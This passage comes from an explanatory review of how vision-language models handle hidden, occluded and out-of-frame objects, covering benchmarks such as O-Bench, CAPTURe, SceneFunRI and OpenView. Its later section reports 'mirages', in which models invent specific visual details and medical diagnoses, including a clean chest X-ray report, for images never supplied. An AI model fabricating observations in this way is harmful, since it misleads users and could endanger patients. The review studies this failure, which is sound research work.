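The second row is the most surprising because the question seems easy. Asked "Is the bottle partially occluded?", half the models wrongly answered "no", and many scored close to 50% on the task as a whole. Most found fewer than half of the occluded objects. Liu and colleagues call this an overly conservative bias, meaning that the models tend to miss real occlusions rather than report false ones. When open models wrongly estimated how much of an object was hidden, they chose too low a range 61.1% of the time. This is a mild bias in the same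 direction, because random errors would be too low about half the time if the correct range was equally often in each position.

"Conservative" is a misleading word for this, because answering that the bottle is not occluded amounts to a definite, false claim that the whole bottle is in view. A cautious answer would be that the image doesn't show where the bottle ends, but the yes-or-no format didn't allow it. In the workshop, the same mistake would produce "a narrow red pipe beside the door frame", with no hint that anything is missing.

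Part of the bias may also be a general tendency to answer "no" that has little to do with occlusion. The first two rows of the table allow a rough check. The researchers randomly swapped the names of the two objects in the first kind of question, so "yes" is right only about half as often as in the second kind. If two thirds of the targets are occluded, a model that always answered "no" would score 67% on the first kind and 33% on the second, and a model that always answered "yes" would score the reverse.

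Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro's scores of 73.1% and 42.9% look like a mild version of the first pattern. Molmo-7B's scores of 56.8% and 64.5% look like the second, and Molmo also answered "yes" too readily on ORIC. Averaging each model's two scores removes most of the effect of a bias toward one answer. Doubao averages 58.0% and Molmo 60.7%, not far above guessing. GPT-4.1 averages 74.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.6%, so these two evidently could detect occlusion much of the time.

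### Heavier occlusion, larger models and more reasoning

Across the 22 models, accuracy on the description questions fell from 57.3% when less than a fifth of the object was hidden to 36.8% when at least two fifths was hidden. Guessing would get 25%, so the models lost nearly two thirds of their advantage over guessing.

Some of that fall is unavoidable. The wrong descriptions differ from the right one mainly in the hidden part, and the more of a sign is covered, the harder it is to infer what was printed there from the rest. The right answer comes from the uncovered photograph, so lucky guesses count as correct. People scored 91.3%, so most of the questions are answerable, but that score is an average over all levels of occlusion, and light occlusion is the most common.

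*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) does report human scores at two levels of coverage. In its test, squares covered 50% or 80% of a street scene, which was shown beside four complete images, one of them the original. People picked the original 96% of the time at 50% coverage and 98% at 80%. GPT-5 fell from 43% to 33%, and Gemini 2.5 from 57% to 37%. So even with 80% of the scene covered, people still had enough information to find the original. But the task is closer to matching than to completion, because it can be solved by comparing the uncovered pieces with each candidate.

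Larger models did better on O-Bench only up to a point. InternVL3's average rose from 46.0 with 14 billion parameters to 51.2 with 38 billion, but was 51.0 with 78 billion. The 38-billion-parameter version also has an image encoder twenty times as large as the 14-billion version's, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the encoder is what limits performance.

Reasoning before answering raised scores by about five points for each of the three models tested with and without it, and by six to eight points on the questions that need context. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash became no better at detecting that an object was partly hidden, scoring 76.6% without reasoning and 76.9% with it.

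### Descriptions that need no picture

Another benchmark seems to contradict O-Bench. In *Bridging Perception and Language*, Watahiki, Doi and colleagues (2025) wrote 122 questions, each pairing a picture with two sentences about something the viewer mentally completes. For a photograph of a glass, the right sentence is that its unseen back seems to be shaped much like its front. The wrong sentence in each pair either describes the completion incorrectly or denies it. In Japanese, the test's main language, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 93% of the time and GPT-4o 89%, while 101 people averaged 94%.

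A control experiment explains most of the difference from O-Bench. When the researchers replaced every picture with a blank one, Claude still scored 91% and GPT-4o 77%. Seeing the pictures helped Claude answer only two or three more of the 122 questions correctly. A model can answer without the picture if it knows, for example, that glasses have backs and drinking straws seldom end in spoons. The test mainly measures this knowledge of how objects usually continue, which these 2024 models mostly had. O-Bench is harder because its wrong descriptions are also plausible.

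The results also depended heavily on language. LLaVA-NeXT-110B scored 60% in Japanese and 90% in English on the same pictures. Every correct Japanese sentence used the verb *mieru*, which literally means "can be seen" but here marks an inference from visual evidence, much like "appears to" in English. Watahiki and colleagues suspect that some models interpreted the verb literally and so rejected correct sentences about hidden parts, but they didn't test this directly.

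### Tests of newer models

There appears to be no published re-run of O-Bench on models from 2026, but three other tests cover some of the same steps.

Maheshwari, Sahu and Verma (2026), in *Do Vision–Language Models Understand 3D Scenes or Just Catalogue Objects?*, asked models for the smallest set of objects to remove so that a named object would be fully visible. Gemini 3.1 gave the exact set 44% of the time and GPT-5.2 24%. When asked for the one swap that would put visible objects into a required order, they were right 97% and 93% of the time. Part of the gap comes from strict scoring, as on Common-O, because every correct set contains at least two objects and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong.

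They trace the failures of a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to its projector. They replaced some of the image patches' vectors with noise, then put the originals back at one stage of the network at a time. Doing this in the encoder or the first language layer restored the model's answer, but doing it in the projector mostly did not. This is weak evidence that the projector loses the layout of the scene, because they studied only failures, so the restored answer was the model's original wrong one. The first language layer also gets its visual information through the projector, so whatever restored the answer there must have survived the projector in the original run.

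Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, found what looks like the opposite of O-Bench's bias. They erased an expected part from the main object in 118 pictures and asked whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original pictures, all ten models reported the part as visible at least 93% of the time. These are some of the results after the erasure:

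| Model | Clearly visible | Hard to see | Not visible (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.9% | 1.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.4% | 16.9% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% |

Gemini scored best and Claude worst. But Claude was the least likely of the ten models to call the missing part clearly visible, and most of its errors were the weaker claim that the part was hard to see. With 118 pictures, each percentage has a margin of error of up to nine points. In one case, a model zoomed in on an aeroplane's tail, where the stabiliser was plainly missing, and attributed its absence to the cropping.

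The two biases may have the same source, though neither team tested this. A model that relies on the kind of object, rather than on where the object's outline stops, could mistake a half-covered bottle for a complete one and an aeroplane without a stabiliser for an ordinary one.

The evidence for the newest models is less direct. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and each model had three tries at each question. On questions about recognising contours, which is related to assigning borders, GPT-6 Astra was right at least once on 69%, compared with 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from the same year differ so much that O-Bench's 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already found easy, so their figures don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. GPT-6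 Astra still missed a panda hidden in zigzag stripes, calling it a cat twice and a tiger once.

### Drawing the hidden part

Some vision systems produce the hidden part as an image instead of describing it. In amodal segmentation, the output is a mask that covers the whole object, including what the occluder hides. Researchers usually score it by intersection over union (IoU):

**IoU = area shared by the predicted and true masks ÷ area covered by either**

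A perfect mask scores 1, but a system can score well without completing anything. If 20% of an extinguisher is hidden and the system outlines only the visible part, its IoU is 0.8. With 60% hidden, the same system scores 0.4. An average over mostly light occlusions is therefore a poor measure of how well a system completes objects.

*Integrating Multimodal Large Language Model Knowledge into Amodal Completion* (2026) separates its results by occlusion and counts a case as hard when more than half the object is hidden. Its method uses a multimodal model's general knowledge to guide the drawing of the hidden region. The method outperformed earlier systems and was the most robust to heavy occlusion. The paper also acknowledges that more than one mask may be valid for the same picture. In ordinary photographs, the "true" mask is often an annotator's judgement.

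Appearance completion also fills in the missing surface. *DeOcc-1-to-3* generates six new views of a partly hidden object from a single image. The method aims to make the views consistent with one another, which is useful for building a 3D model, but consistent views can still differ from the real object.

If the door frame hides the extinguisher's gauge, the photograph looks the same whether the gauge is intact or broken off, so even a better image generator can only guess which to paint. The painted gauge may also mislead people more than a written description would, because it looks just like a photographed one, whereas a description can include "probably".

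Recovering the real object takes new evidence. *Towards Reconstructing and Recognizing Objects behind Fragmented Occlusion using Video* (2026) gets it from additional frames. When scattered clutter such as foliage hides an object, different frames show different pieces of it through the gaps, and the method combines them. CLIP then chose among 24 labels. On single frames it failed once the clutter covered more than 30% of the view, but on the combined images it was always right with up to 90% covered. The correct label was "ape" throughout, so the test shows little about other objects. In the workshop, the equivalent would be a second photograph taken from one step to the side.

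## Counting and locating objects that are out of sight

When no part of an object is visible, a model can only infer it from regularities that link the hidden part of the scene to the visible part. In the workshop photograph, if the rack of clamps continues behind the door frame, the even spacing of the clamps on either side suggests how many are hidden. If there is a bench grinder on the workbench, there is probably a socket nearby, even if the bench hides it. Workshops often have a pillar drill, so there may be one behind the photographer, although nothing in the picture specifically indicates it. Researchers have built a benchmark for each of these kinds of inference.

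### Patterns that continue behind an occluder

*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin et al., 2025) covered part of a regular arrangement of objects with a black box and asked VLMs for the total number of objects. One photograph shows twelve cans in three rows of four. The box hides six of them but leaves the top row and the left-hand column in view, so a person can find the total by multiplying three by four.

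The benchmark has 924 real photographs, with an average of 61 objects, 14 of them hidden. It also has 1,250 synthetic images of 5 to 15 dots or squares in a rectangle, circle or triangle. The instructions tell the model to assume that the pattern continues behind the box, so the picture and the instructions together support a single answer. For each image, the error is:

**error = 100 × |true count − answer| ÷ (true count + answer)**

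A response without a usable number counts as a 100% error. In one photograph of bottle caps, GPT-4o counted 18 visible caps, estimated that the box hid 5 more, and answered 23. The true total was 19, so the error is the difference between the two totals (4) divided by their sum (42), or 9.5%. The ordinary percentage error would be 21%, about twice as large. An error of 15% on this scale means an answer about a third too high or a quarter too low.

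| Model | Real, nothing covered | Real, part covered | Synthetic, nothing covered | Synthetic, part covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.34% | 14.75% | 5.90% | 9.71% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 18.96% | 29.33% | 6.63% | 11.74% |
| InternVL2-8B | 26.17% | 32.90% | 16.44% | 17.57% |
| Molmo-7B | 25.90% | 32.49% | 8.40% | 17.73% |

Three students who were new to the task had an error of 3.79% on 100 of the covered photographs and 0.92% on 100 of the covered synthetic images. On the same images, GPT-4o's errors were 14.09% and 8.40%. All four models date from 2024.

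Much of the models' error is ordinary miscounting. GPT-4o's error on real photographs was 13.34% even with nothing covered. On the synthetic images, a counter that found every visible object and ignored the hidden ones would have an error of about 16%, judging by the average numbers of objects. GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL had lower errors than that, so they must have allowed for the hidden dots with some success.

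CountGD, a specialised program that counts only visible objects, had an error of 10.34% on the 149 partly covered real photographs that came from outside its training data. All four VLMs had higher errors. They improved considerably when Pothiraj and colleagues put CountGD's count into the prompt, but overall they still did worse than CountGD alone. The VLMs' attempts to add the hidden objects evidently made the totals less accurate on balance.

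### What the extra help shows

To find out where the errors came from, the researchers gave three of the models extra information about the covered photographs. In one condition, the models received the coordinates of the visible objects, and in a second, the coordinates of all the objects. In another, an image generator filled in the covered area and the models counted the objects in the result.

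| Model | No help | Coordinates of visible objects | Coordinates of all objects | Covered area filled in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.75% | 9.20% | 2.93% | 15.89% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 29.33% | 17.70% | 9.62% | 22.64% |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.90% | 25.13% | 17.48% | 31.12% |

A model given all the coordinates only has to count the entries in a list, so GPT-4o's remaining 2.93% error comes from miscounting that list. Its 14.75% error divides into about 5.6 points for finding and counting the visible objects, 6.3 for inferring the hidden ones and 2.9 for counting the list. This division is rough, because the coordinates of the visible objects also make the pattern easier to work out. Still, it suggests that hidden objects add more to GPT-4o's error than the 1.4-point difference between covered and uncovered photographs implies. An uncovered photograph has more visible objects to miscount,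 which offsets part of the error the box adds.

The image generator could do little to improve GPT-4o's results. Even a perfect fill would only restore the original photograph, on which GPT-4o's error was 13.34%, and the generator sometimes failed to continue the pattern.

The models mostly recognised the patterns. With part of the image covered, GPT-4o chose correctly between a rectangle, a triangle and a circle 79% of the time. It was worse at using the pattern to count the objects, partly because it favoured familiar totals. For synthetic images with thirteen objects, it answered "twelve" 32 times and "thirteen" only 7 times. Twelve is a dozen and fits a three-by-four grid, so it may be a good guess in everyday life, but in this benchmark it was no more likely to be correct than nearby numbers.

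GPT-4o also made logical mistakes. In a photograph of nuts, it multiplied six by six to get 36, then added 9 for a hidden three-by-three block. A complete six-by-six grid already includes the hidden nuts, so GPT-4o counted them twice. The true total was 42, so its answer of 45 has an error of only 3.4%, which shows that a nearly correct count can come from unsound reasoning.

An ordinary photograph has no accompanying instruction to assume that a pattern continues out of sight, and that assumption may be wrong. For example, if a door frame hides part of a regular arrangement of clamps, someone may have taken a clamp from the hidden part.

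### Places suggested by function

*SceneFunRI* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested inferences like the one about the socket. VLMs got a picture of a room and a task, such as "Unplug the lamp on the side table", and had to draw a box around the place where the object needed for the task would be. The object was always inside the frame but completely hidden.

The right answers come from three-dimensional scans of 230 indoor scenes, in which annotators had marked functional parts such as handles and sockets. Software found video frames in which something completely blocked the camera's view of a part, then calculated where the part would appear in the picture if nothing were in the way. This produced 1,232 candidates. The researchers kept 855 after removing duplicates and cases where the picture gave too little evidence or allowed several plausible locations in different directions.

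An answer counts as correct if the model's box contains the whole target and covers less than a quarter of the picture. A looser score allows up to half. A separate measure is the average distance between the corners of the model's box and those of the target, as a percentage of the picture's width and height.

| | Correct, box under a quarter | Correct, box under half | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
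| People | 66.4% | 66.4% | 13.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.2% | 17.2% | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told to consider only hidden areas | 25.0% | 31.2% | 31.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, told where such objects usually are | 5.3% | 5.6% | 28.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 12.6% | 16.1% | 39.8 |

Gemini 3 Flash scored highest of the 16 models, at 15.2%, but a strategy that ignores the picture might score higher. If the targets were small and evenly spread, a box covering just under a quarter of the picture, always drawn in the same place, would contain the target nearly a quarter of the time. Gemini probably drew tight boxes, as it would around visible objects, and narrowly missed, so its low score doesn't show that it couldn't estimate roughly where the targets were.

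The results with different instructions fit this explanation. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini to ignore visible objects, its score rose to 25.0% even though its boxes were slightly farther from the targets, so it was probably drawing larger boxes. When they told it where hidden objects tend to be, for example that sockets are often behind furniture, its score fell to 5.3% but the distance barely changed. They attribute the fall to a gap between language understanding and spatial grounding, but smaller boxes would also lower the score.

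Box size doesn't explain the gap between Gemini and people. People scored the same under both limits, so their success didn't depend on drawing very large boxes, and their average distance was less than half of Gemini's. People still failed in a third of cases, even after the researchers had removed the ambiguous ones, so knowing what an object is for often isn't enough to locate it.

Visible objects also caused errors. Two Qwen models chose a visible power switch when asked for a socket near a washbasin. For "Close the door", several models correctly chose the area near the door frame but got the height of the hidden handle wrong.

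### Ruling places out

The researchers also tried a process of elimination with Gemini 3 Flash:

1. Software divides the picture into two halves and outlines them.
2. The model picks the half that is less likely to contain the target.
3. Software discards that half, divides the remaining one in the other direction and returns to step 2.

The distance fell with each round. After the fourth, when a sixteenth of the picture was left, it was below the 28.7 that Gemini achieved by answering directly. Chen and colleagues conclude that current VLMs are better at ruling out unlikely places than at naming the right one.

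Part of the improvement is automatic, because a smaller box has corners closer together. With small, evenly spread targets, the whole picture would score about 77, and discarding halves at random would lower this to about 54 after four rounds. A model that never made a mistake would reach about 19. Gemini's result is much closer to 19 than to 54, so it could clearly tell likely areas from unlikely ones. But the evidence that elimination works better than a direct answer comes from one model and one measure, and that measure favours small boxes near the target.

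Gemini also had no good rule for when to stop, and kept discarding areas after it had removed the unlikely ones. A robot could use elimination more safely because it can search the remaining places.

### Beyond the edge of the picture

A panorama records the view in every direction, so software can cut an ordinary picture out of it and use the rest to check answers about what lies outside the frame. *OpenView* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for 1,155 multiple-choice questions about 77 panoramas. About half are contextual questions, which ask what would most likely be outside the view. The rest are directional questions, which ask what would appear if the camera turned or tilted. Each question has five options, so random guessing scores 20% on average. The last option can be a combination such as "Both A and C".

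| | Contextual | Directional | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.0% | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.6% | 62.4% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.5% | 59.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5 | 70.9% | 57.0% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5, with a description instead of the picture | 63.8% | 44.5% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.1% | 48.4% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B after training | 77.1% | 57.2% | 67.2% |

Ten people answered 11 questions each, so their score of 83.0% on contextual questions has a margin of error of around 10 points. Gemini 3 Flash is so close to that score that it is not clearly worse than people at judging what kinds of things are likely to be nearby. On directional questions it scored 27 points lower than people, which is far too large a gap to be chance.

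When the researchers replaced the picture with GPT-4o's description of the visible objects, GPT-5 kept 86% of its advantage over guessing on contextual questions and 66% on directional ones. Annotators had already reviewed the questions that a model could answer from such descriptions, about a quarter of the total. Knowing which objects tend to appear together evidently accounts for most of a model's advantage on contextual questions, but directional questions, which involve turning the camera, also require knowing where things are.

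One mistake Chen and colleagues describe is treating an object's absence from the picture as evidence that it isn't nearby. A photograph of one wall of a workshop is very weak evidence of whether there is a pillar drill against the opposite wall. The models also overlooked visible evidence roughly three times as often on directional questions as on contextual ones.

The researchers then trained four open models on about 158,000 automatically written questions about other panoramas. The models' average accuracy rose from 48.3% to 62.3%. Much of this gain came from the weakest model, LLaVA-NeXT, which rose from 35.6% to 60.6%, while the other three gained about 10 points on average. Accuracy rose more on contextual questions (17 points) than on directional ones (11). The best of the trained models still scored 19 points below people.

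The same procedure produced the training questions and the first drafts of the test questions, so the models may have improved partly by learning what correct options tend to look like. That can't be the whole explanation, because two of the trained models also improved on MindCube, a separate benchmark about working out a layout from several views. One rose from 31.0% to 37.7% and the other from 29.2% to 41.5%.

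A model can also pick the correct option by luck, so the models had to explain their choices, and GPT-5 mini was used to grade the explanations. When both the choice and the explanation had to be right, GPT-5.4 had the highest score, 63.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash fell to 52.6%. GPT-5 mini's grades agreed only moderately with those of human judges, and nobody assessed the people's explanations.

### How people remember the edge of a picture

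In 1989, the psychologist Helene Intraub and a colleague reported that people remembered photographs of scenes as showing more of the surroundings than they really did. *Object-based attention during scene perception elicits boundary contraction in memory* recounts that many later studies reproduced this effect, which became known as boundary extension. One explanation is that viewers mentally construct the scene beyond the frame and later remember some of what they constructed as part of the picture. This memory error resembles a hallucination in a VLM's answer.

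Psychologists have since disputed how general boundary extension is. The University of Chicago's *Why images may appear closer—or farther—than they actually are* describes a 2020 experiment by Wilma Bainbridge and Chris Baker with 1,000 images and 2,000 participants. Each participant saw an image, then a scrambled image, then the original again, and judged whether it now looked closer or farther away. Close-ups of objects tended to produce boundary extension, and views of whole scenes the opposite, boundary contraction. Bainbridge and Baker proposed that contraction may be just as common.

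Intraub (2020), in *Searching for boundary extension*, praised the experiment but argued that it didn't justify sweeping conclusions such as removing boundary extension from textbooks.

In *Scene Memories Are Biased Toward High-Probability Views*, Lin, Hafri and Bonner (2022) offered an explanation for both effects. They used 10,335 indoor images with measured distances to work out how far away the contents of a typical view are. They then showed people photographs taken from closer than usual, a typical distance and farther than usual, using a procedure much like Bainbridge and Baker's. People remembered the close views as wider than they were and the distant views as narrower, and had no consistent bias for the typical ones.

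The odds rule would predict this for memory after a brief glimpse. But the shifts were small. In the first experiment, they averaged 0.15 in each direction, on a scale where 1 means "a bit" closer or farther.

Distance may not be the only factor. Greene and Trivedi (2023), in *Spatial Scene Memories Are Biased Towards a Fixed Amount of Semantic Information*, found boundary extension for images with little meaningful content and contraction for those with a lot, even after accounting for distance. *The Accuracy and Precision of Memory for Natural Scenes* found no bias either way when 107 people picked outdoor views from sets that differed in steps of 25 centimetres. Boundary extension evidently occurs for some pictures, but it isn't a general rule.

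The comparison with VLMs is loose. The people in these experiments misjudged how far a view extended, usually by a little, after the picture had gone. A VLM that lists a pillar drill that isn't in the frame makes a much more specific mistake, and it has the picture available throughout.

### Combining weak clues

Clues that are inconclusive on their own can sometimes locate a hidden object when combined. In *What's in the Box?*, Ying, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short videos of someone shaking two closed boxes. The participants knew which two to five household objects were inside and rated how likely each object was to be in each box.

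The researchers compared these ratings with those of a program that combines the clues using Bayes' theorem:

1. A language model estimates the size and stiffness of each object from its name, and Gemini 2.0 Flash estimates the size of the boxes from the video.
2. The program lists every way of dividing the objects between the boxes, leaving neither box empty.
3. It tests how often the objects in each arrangement would fit, varying the estimated sizes to allow for error.
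4. A sound-recognition model scores how well the noise from each box matches the objects in it.
5. The program multiplies the two results for each arrangement, then adds up the arrangements that put a given object in a given box.

In one video, a yoga mat, a laptop and a pillow were hidden in two boxes. There are six ways to divide them if neither box is empty. The mat was unlikely to fit in the smaller box, which leaves three likely arrangements. Size alone didn't show where the laptop and pillow were, but a knocking sound suggested which box held the laptop. The program's ratings were close to people's. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the same video and sound, rated all three objects as likely to be in the same box.

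Across the 20 videos analysed, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.78 for the full program, 0.55 using only sound, 0.52 using only size and 0.31 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini had supplied the program's box sizes, so the size-only version relied on visual information that Gemini could extract, yet it correlated better with people's ratings than Gemini did. This suggests that Gemini had trouble partly because it combined the clues poorly, although it may also have handled the sound badly.

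These correlations measure agreement with people rather than accuracy. Ying and colleagues also left out five videos on which people disagreed, and Gemini 2.0 Flash was the only multimodal model they tested. The experiment is good evidence that people combine such clues roughly as Bayes' theorem prescribes, but weaker evidence about VLMs in general.

### Which regularities make these guesses accurate

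Physical limits have few exceptions. For example, a rigid object can't be in a box that is too small for it. But these limits mostly show where an object isn't. Knowing that the yoga mat isn't in the small box reveals where it is only because there is just one other box.

A repeated pattern can be much more informative, and the visible part of the picture shows how reliable the pattern is. Suppose the clamp rack has 20 visible hooks, all with clamps on them, and 4 more behind the door frame. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such problems, gives an 84% chance that the hidden hooks are all full: (20 + 1) ÷ (20 + 4 + 1). If one of the visible hooks is empty, the chance falls to 70%. The calculation assumes that the hidden hooks are like the visible ones and that, before looking, every possible share of full hooks was equally likely. So even when every visible hook is full,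 an exact total is likely but not established.

Knowing how objects work is more useful for inferring that a hidden object exists than for locating it. A plugged-in lamp needs a socket, but the socket could be almost anywhere the cable reaches. A hidden door handle is easier to locate, because handles are usually on the side away from the hinges and at a similar height from door to door.

The kind of scene is usually the weakest guide to what is out of sight, because any particular workshop lacks most of the things that would fit in one. Multiple-choice scores can make guesses based on the kind of scene look more reliable than they are, since a model only has to pick the likeliest option. A pillar drill could be the likeliest of five options and still have only a 30% chance of being behind the photographer, so a model that stated it as fact would be wrong in seven workshops out of ten. Picking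 the likeliest option is also not enough for a driver passing a parked van, who needs to know how likely it is that a pedestrian is behind it.

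## Answers given without the relevant image

Suppose a user asks "What is behind the door frame?" but the workshop photograph fails to upload, so the model receives only the question. The model has no red strip to weigh against the prior, so it should point out that the picture is missing. VLMs often describe a picture anyway. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) named this behaviour in *Mirage*. A mirage is an answer that describes visual details when the relevant image was missing, blank or wrong. It can still be correct, but only as a lucky guess.

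### Questions sent without pictures

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, licence plates, birds and circuit diagrams. They gave models only the questions, with no hint that a picture was missing. GPT-5 judged the responses, and any that mentioned neither the missing picture nor the need for one counted as a mirage. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave mirages more than 60% of the time on average across the categories.

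The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and the number of people in a crowd as 98. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, and either description would have looked ordinary on its own.

Small additions to the prompt raised the mirage rate. When told to base their statements on the visual evidence, most models gave mirages 90–100% of the time. Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rate, and even produced mirages in the chat apps, where models otherwise noticed missing images more often than they did through the developer interfaces. The line has much the same effect as the false assumptions in HalluScope's questions. It normally indicates that there is an attachment, but software that adds it automatically could do so even when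 the upload has failed.

### Imagined medical images

Mirages could do the most obvious harm in medicine. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image: a mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They told the model there was one attachment but attached nothing, and they repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and "no diagnosis" were among the most common results, but diseases were more common overall. Common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

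Part of this skew may reflect a reasonable prior. The prompt asked for a "final diagnosis", and people tend to have brain scans because they have symptoms. The researchers didn't compare the answers with the rate of disease in real images sent with such a request. Even a perfectly calibrated prior wouldn't justify telling a particular patient that a mole is a melanoma.

Mirages can also be falsely reassuring. When the researchers asked GPT-5 whether a chest X-ray they had not provided showed anything abnormal, it wrote a structured radiology report that found no acute abnormality. This may be more dangerous than inventing a disease, because a patient told they have melanoma will probably see a doctor, who can examine the mole, while a patient told that nothing is wrong may not seek further care.

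### Benchmark scores without pictures

Asadi and colleagues then asked four models the questions from six benchmarks, with and without the pictures or video frames. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average, and the averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%.

These percentages include correct answers that random guessing would produce. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, guessing gets 20%. The published counts allow a correction for this:

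| Model | Without pictures | With pictures | Accuracy kept | Kept after subtracting guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |

The corrected figures are still high, but they vary a lot between models. Asadi and colleagues write that, in every case they tested, accuracy without pictures exceeded the accuracy gained by adding them. By the corrected figures, this isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 39.9 points from the pictures.

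GPT-5.1 did worse at answering questions without their images on all three benchmarks tested when researchers told it that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, this instruction lowered its accuracy in 23 subjects and raised it in 5. The researchers suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in a benchmark when it answers as if there were a picture, but not when it is told to guess. The instruction might also have made GPT-5.1 more hesitant, and they tried only one model and one wording. Either way, benchmark designers who look for questions that don't need a picture by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

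To test how well a model could answer from text alone, the researchers trained a small text-only model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They left out the X-rays. On held-out questions, the model beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

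Unlike the radiologists, the model had studied 100,000 sample questions, and it had evidently learned which wordings and options tend to go with correct answers. The result is strong evidence that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require reading X-rays. It is not evidence that anyone could diagnose patients this way, because a real patient's X-ray doesn't come with answer options.

### Whether models also ignore the pictures they have

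A model's answer to a question without its picture shows what the model does with the question alone. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that VLMs mostly ignore pictures, and their results don't show it. Testing whether a model uses a picture requires comparing its answers with and without it. A user can do this by removing the image, and researchers do it with blank images in some driving tests.

The same study provides some of the best evidence that models do use pictures. The researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without a picture, which left about a quarter of each of three benchmarks. With pictures, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% of the remaining MMMU-Pro questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 72.8%. Neither had got any of these right without pictures, and guessing again could not have produced scores that high.

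On MicroVQA, a set of five-option microscopy questions, the two models got only 15.4% and 23.2% of the remaining questions right, about what guessing would give. But the filter makes the remaining questions unusually hard. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter removes many questions because of lucky guesses. It also tends to keep questions whose wording points to the wrong answer, so, as with ORIC, even a model that weighed the evidence sensibly would do badly.

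How much an image helps depends on the question. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) gave five models questions from ten areas, with and without images. On questions about scanned documents, average accuracy was 12% without the image and 89% with it. On the medical benchmark MedXpertQA-MM, it was 41% without the image and 43% with it. That small gain probably understates how much medical images help, because the researchers limited most answers to 128 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. When Asadi and colleagues let models reason at length on the same benchmark, the three models in the table gained between 17 and 40 points from the images.

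Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs of mirages inside two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, while the picture was present:

1. GPT-4o mini rephrased each question four times, and the model answered every version with and without the picture.
2. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, the researchers labelled the response with the picture "mirage-like". If the run without the picture ended in a statement that the model couldn't answer, they labelled it "non-mirage-like".
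3. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the label from the model's internal activations during the run with the picture.

The main comparison used pairs of responses to the same picture and almost the same question. Linear probes on the language model's layers were right 57% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier given only the text of the responses was right 45% to 67% of the time. The activations therefore seem to hold some information that the wording doesn't, although in one case the probe was only about one percentage point more accurate than the text classifier.

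It is less clear what that information represents. If a picture supports the answer a model would have given without it, the model can use the picture and still give the same answer, so its response can be labelled "mirage-like". The "non-mirage-like" label depends entirely on the run without the picture. The probes may therefore be measuring whether a particular wording would make the model detect a missing picture, rather than whether the model used the picture it had. Some probes reached 97% using the difference between the activations from the two runs, but that input included the run without the picture, which also helped to set the label.

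Ben-Levi and colleagues suspect that some mirages come from patterns in the text and others from something like a false image that the model forms internally. The probes did best on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, where GPT-5 mini classified 98% of the questions behind mirage-like responses as needing the picture, compared with 50% to 58% in the other two benchmarks. If the distinction between the two sources is real, removing textual clues from training data wouldn't affect the second kind of mirage. The researchers present the distinction as a hypothesis because they didn't alter the activations to see whether the answers changed.

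### Why training leaves room for mirages

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way developers train VLMs. Each training example has an image V, a question Q and a correct answer A. Developers train the model to minimise the loss −log p(A | Q, V), where p(A | Q, V) is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer given the question and image. The loss is zero when this probability is 1.

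The lowest average loss possible is H(A | Q, V), the entropy of the answer given the question and image. Entropy measures uncertainty, so this is the uncertainty that remains when both are known. A model that ignores images can do no better than H(A | Q), the uncertainty that remains when only the question is known. The gap between the two is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q), the amount that the image reveals about the answer beyond what the question already reveals:

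**I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)**

Suppose the question is always "What is the red object?", the answer is always an extinguisher or a gas cylinder, and the picture always shows which. H(A | Q, V) is then zero. The gap depends on how common each answer is:

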